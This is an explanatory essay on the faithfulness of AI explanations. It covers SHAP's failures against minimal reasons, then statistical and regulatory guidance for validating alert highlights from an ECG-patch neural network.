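Marques-Silva and Huang use minimal reasons to test SHAP. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal reason and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree with four inputs in which only the first is irrelevant to a particular decision, yet that input has the largest absolute SHAP score.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist beyond this one tree, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for every even number of inputs from four up, there is a function whose SHAP scores are zero for a relevant input and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

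For example, suppose a fan controller has two inputs, m for manual mode and k for a cold motor. In manual mode, the fan always runs at speed 1. In automatic mode, it runs at speed 0 if the motor is cold and speed 4 if it is warm. When the controller is in manual mode and the motor is cold, the only minimal reason for speed 1 is {m}, because temperature has no effect in manual mode.

SHAP compares average speeds. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.5. Knowing only that the mode (m) is manual makes it 1, and knowing only that the motor (k) is cold makes it 0.5. Adding m first therefore changes the average by −0.5, and adding it second changes it by +0.5, so its SHAP score, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Adding k first changes the average by −1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its score is −0.5. SHAP thus gives no credit to the mode,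 although manual mode alone set the speed, and attributes the whole difference from the average to the motor temperature, which had no effect.

These SHAP scores are exact, so taking more samples or using a faster chip would not help. They correctly describe how the average speed changes as information arrives, but they would lead a technician who wants to know why the fan is at speed 1 to check the temperature sensor, where nothing explains the speed.

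It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares SHAP scores with relevance on whole datasets and finds decisions in which an irrelevant input scores higher than a relevant one. SHAP was more trustworthy on a dataset where nearly all the inputs were relevant. For the motor's alarm, SHAP with a baseline of zero agrees with the minimal reasons in both models.

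Relevance also doesn't measure how often an input matters. An input that could change the decision in only one of a billion possible cases counts as much as one that could change it in half of them, so a single strange case can force a solver to include in the reason an input that no engineer would mention. SHAP is better suited to describing typical influence, provided it averages over realistic inputs. If a technician needs to know which readings were enough to cause a particular alarm, a minimal reason lists them, and the solver's counterexamples show why each one is needed.

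## The evidence needed before release and in use

A minimal reason explains one alarm, but a developer has to decide whether to ship explanations for thousands of future alarms. Suppose a chest patch records the heart's electrical activity in ten-second strips. An 8-bit network on the patch raises an alert when it detects a dangerous run of fast beats, and a phone app then highlights the part of the strip that "triggered the alert". The wearer and a cardiologist will both take that phrase as fact, so the developer needs to know how often the highlighted part did trigger the alert.

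### Fixing the claim

The claim that the highlighted beats "triggered the alert" is too vague to test. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as what it means for an input to be absent. The developer can make the claim testable by stating that the patch would not have raised the alert if the highlighted beats had been ordinary beats from the same wearer. Running the network on a strip edited this way shows whether that is true.

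The claim deliberately leaves out whether the alert was medically right (accuracy) and whether a cardiologist would have picked the same beats (plausibility). The highlight also needs a length limit, say three seconds, because one that covered the whole strip would nearly always pass. Replacing three seconds of an eight-second run may not stop the alert, in which case the app should report that no short stretch accounts for it.

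The explanation method may have found the highlight by replacing parts of the recording with ordinary beats. It would then be almost certain to pass a test that used the same beats, so the tester should take replacements from another part of the wearer's recording. The cuts should fall between beats, or the network may react to the join. As a control, the tester replaces an equally long stretch outside the highlight, which should usually leave the alert on.

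### Testing the file that ships

Even the right model file can behave differently on different hardware. Nguyen and Hy describe frameworks such as TensorRT and ONNX Runtime, which translate a trained model into code for a particular chip. These frameworks can use operator fusion, which merges neighbouring steps of the calculation and can change when numbers are rounded. For example, a network that rounds 2.4 and 2.4 before adding them gets 4, but a fused version that rounds only the sum, 4.8, gets 5.

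The developer therefore has to record the versions of the runtime, firmware, signal filter and explanation software, along with a hash of the model file (a short code that changes if the file changes). *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), similarly recommends recording which device version a study used for each patient.

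The tester then feeds stored recordings into the patch through a test connection and reads out the results. A workbench simulator can replace the patch for most of this testing if its outputs match the patch's exactly on a large set of strips. That set has to include edited strips, because the test depends on them as much as on the originals.

### Choosing the cases

The test of the highlights should include false alarms. When a loose electrode sets off the alert, a correct highlight lets the cardiologist see that the network reacted to noise. Park and colleagues scored heatmaps only on photographs that the network had classified correctly, and a developer who did the same would learn nothing about false alarms. Missed runs produce no alert and no highlight, so they belong in the accuracy test.

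The sample also needs to include rare types of wearer, such as people with pacemakers. For performance studies, the FDA draft lists sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinic and recording equipment among the groupings to analyse separately. The same list suits a test of explanations.

Leaving out difficult cases can make a product look better than it is. The FDA draft gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One seems more accurate because it rejects more photographs as low quality, which removes hard cases. The patch could also look better than it is by withholding highlights. If it withholds 100 of 1,000 highlights and 9 of the other 900 fail the test, the failure rate is 1% when the tester ignores the withheld cases and 10.9% when all of them count as failures. The draft recommends this kind of worst-case calculation for rejected images. The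 developer should report both rates.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the claim holds for all n independent alerts in a test. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 alerts, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the failure rate were higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of alerts gives nearly the same value.

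| Alerts tested | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 630 | 2 | 1.0% |

These bounds are one-sided, but according to the FDA draft, evaluations typically use two-sided 95% intervals. With those, the upper limit for 300 clean cases is 1.2%, and lowering it to 1% takes 368 clean cases.

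A test that allows no failures can reject a good product. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the patch has a 55% chance of handling 300 alerts without a failure. A test of 630 alerts that allows two failures supports the same 1% bound, and the patch would have an 87% chance of passing it.

The calculation also assumes that the alerts are independent, but ten alerts from one person are not. Whatever makes the explanation fail once, such as an unusual heartbeat, may well make it fail every time. In the extreme case where each wearer's alerts all pass or all fail together, 300 alerts from 30 people count as only 30 cases, and the bound rises to 9.5%. The FDA draft warns that ignoring repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow. Using one alert per person avoids the problem.

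A bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 6 of the 300 people have pacemakers and none of their explanations fails, the failure rate for pacemaker wearers could still be as high as 39%. If all the recordings came from patients lying in hospital beds, the 1% bound may not hold for people out running.

### Setting limits and repeating the test

The developer has to set the pass limits before seeing any results. Reasonable limits would be an upper bound of 1% over all alerts and 5% for each important group. The 5% bound requires at least 59 alerts per group. The overall figure should exclude any extra pacemaker wearers recruited to reach 59, because including them would overrepresent that group. The control also needs a limit, such as at least 90% of alerts staying on when beats outside the highlight are replaced.

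Whether 1% is low enough depends on how the cardiologist uses the highlight, so statistics can't determine it. A wrong highlight matters little if the cardiologist reads the whole strip anyway, but a lot if the app shows only the highlight.

After any update to the network, runtime, firmware, filter or explanation software, the developer reruns the stored strips. If every output and highlight is identical on thousands of original and edited strips, the old evidence still largely applies. If some differ, the developer has to repeat the full test on new people. Strips the developer has used to fix faults no longer give a fair estimate, because the fixes have in effect tuned the new version to them.

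US rules let a manufacturer agree on certain updates with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final guidance on these plans to August 18, 2025. A developer could include the explanation test among the checks in such a plan.

### Monitoring in the field

Once people wear the patch, nobody knows the correct diagnosis for most alerts, and the recordings should stay on the device as far as possible. The highlight is meant to show which beats led the network to raise the alert, so testing it requires no diagnosis. After each alert, the patch can replace the highlighted beats with stored ordinary beats and run the network again. If the alert persists, the app withholds the highlight and the patch adds one to a counter.

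Only the counters have to leave the device. Suppose 0.5% of highlights failed this check in trials, and 10,000 wearers each have one alert in a week. The manufacturer would expect about 50 failures, give or take about 7, and 100 would be a clear sign that something had changed.

Other counters can record how often the patch raises an alert, how often it rejects a strip as too noisy, and where in the strip the highlights fall. These figures might reveal possible causes of declining performance listed in the FDA draft, including changes in the patients, the input data and users' behaviour. For example, if a new batch of electrodes produced a spike at the start of each recording, the counters could record more alerts, with highlights bunched at the beginning. But the counters can't show whether those alerts are medically right. To check this, cardiologists would have to review a small sample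 of full recordings from wearers who have agreed to share them.

The patch can also store a few test strips with the outputs and highlights it should produce, and rerun them every week. At 250 measurements a second and two bytes each, a ten-second strip takes 5 kB, so 20 strips take 100 kB. A mismatch would reveal a corrupted file or a faulty update, but the test would not detect a change in the wearers because the stored strips stay the same.

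### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as amended to July 27, 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. They must also state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, but the article does not require providers to test explanations.

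Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able "to correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody can correctly interpret an alert using a false highlight. This argument is the best basis in these articles for requiring faithful explanations, but Article 14 contains no test, measure or limit.

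Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes uses such as hiring and education, so it does not apply to a device that is high-risk only because it is a medical product. None of the three articles requires testing whether explanations are faithful.

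The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The original date for Annex III systems was August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

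The heart patch would normally fall under the 2028 date. Medical devices remain in the high-risk regime, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, although the industry association MedTech Europe had lobbied for a separate route (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke describes another Commission proposal, which would move medical devices to a different part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

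### Guidance and standards elsewhere

The FDA draft is more explicit than the EU law. It warns that explainability tools and visualizations could "significantly mislead users" if they are poorly designed or developers have not validated them for the people who will use them. It therefore recommends that developers validate them "through appropriate testing", but it doesn't specify what the testing has to establish. A study showing that cardiologists understand and like the highlight might seem to satisfy this recommendation, even if the highlight had nothing to do with the alert.

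The recommendation also has no legal force. The document dates from January 2025 and was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalizing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version would be nonbinding. The draft's monitoring plans are also mostly optional for devices cleared as equivalent to an existing one.

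In US law, explanations can also affect whether software counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists, as one criterion, whether the software lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. An unfaithful explanation would show the professional a basis that the software had not used.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers explainability in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance, so it can recommend a test of faithfulness but cannot require one. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the specifications include explainability, and that the assurance required would depend on a system's authority and its effect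 on safety. A second proposal is meant to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification on explainability, describes approaches and methods that suit the needs of different groups, such as users and regulators. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. A supplier's statement that a product follows the specification does not replace test results from the deployed model.

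### Explanations or performance tests

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that medicine should rely less on explanations, because present methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and thorough performance testing is a better safeguard.

A study of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports their view. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on the records of about 27,700 patients at a Michigan hospital, when many other US hospitals were already using it. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Explanations of individual alerts would probably not have revealed this poor performance. An explanation could have correctly given a fast pulse or a fever as the reason for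 an alert, and the patients that the tool missed had no alert to explain.

A test set can contain the same misleading cue that a model learned to rely on in training. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a classifier that recognized horses in a standard collection of photographs. Heatmaps highlighted a line of text naming the picture's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The test photographs came from the same collection, so good accuracy on them did not reveal that the classifier relied on the text.

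The heart patch could learn a similar shortcut. If most recordings of dangerous runs came from one hospital, the network might learn to recognize the electrical hum of that hospital's equipment. The FDA draft warns about such misleading patterns when different groups of patients come from different sites. Testing at a new hospital would probably reveal a drop in accuracy, but a heatmap could help the developer find the cause, perhaps before the patch reached any patients.

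The horse example also shows a good way to use an explanation. The heatmap suggested a cause, and the edited photographs confirmed it. A developer looking for faults can work with an unreliable explanation method because a false lead only wastes some time, but a cardiologist reading an alert has no chance to check the explanation this way.

If the developer can afford only one large study, that study should measure how well the patch detects dangerous runs in daily use. A patch that missed two-thirds of them would be a bad product even with perfectly faithful highlights. But if the highlights fail their test, the developer can leave them out and show the cardiologist the whole ten-second strip.
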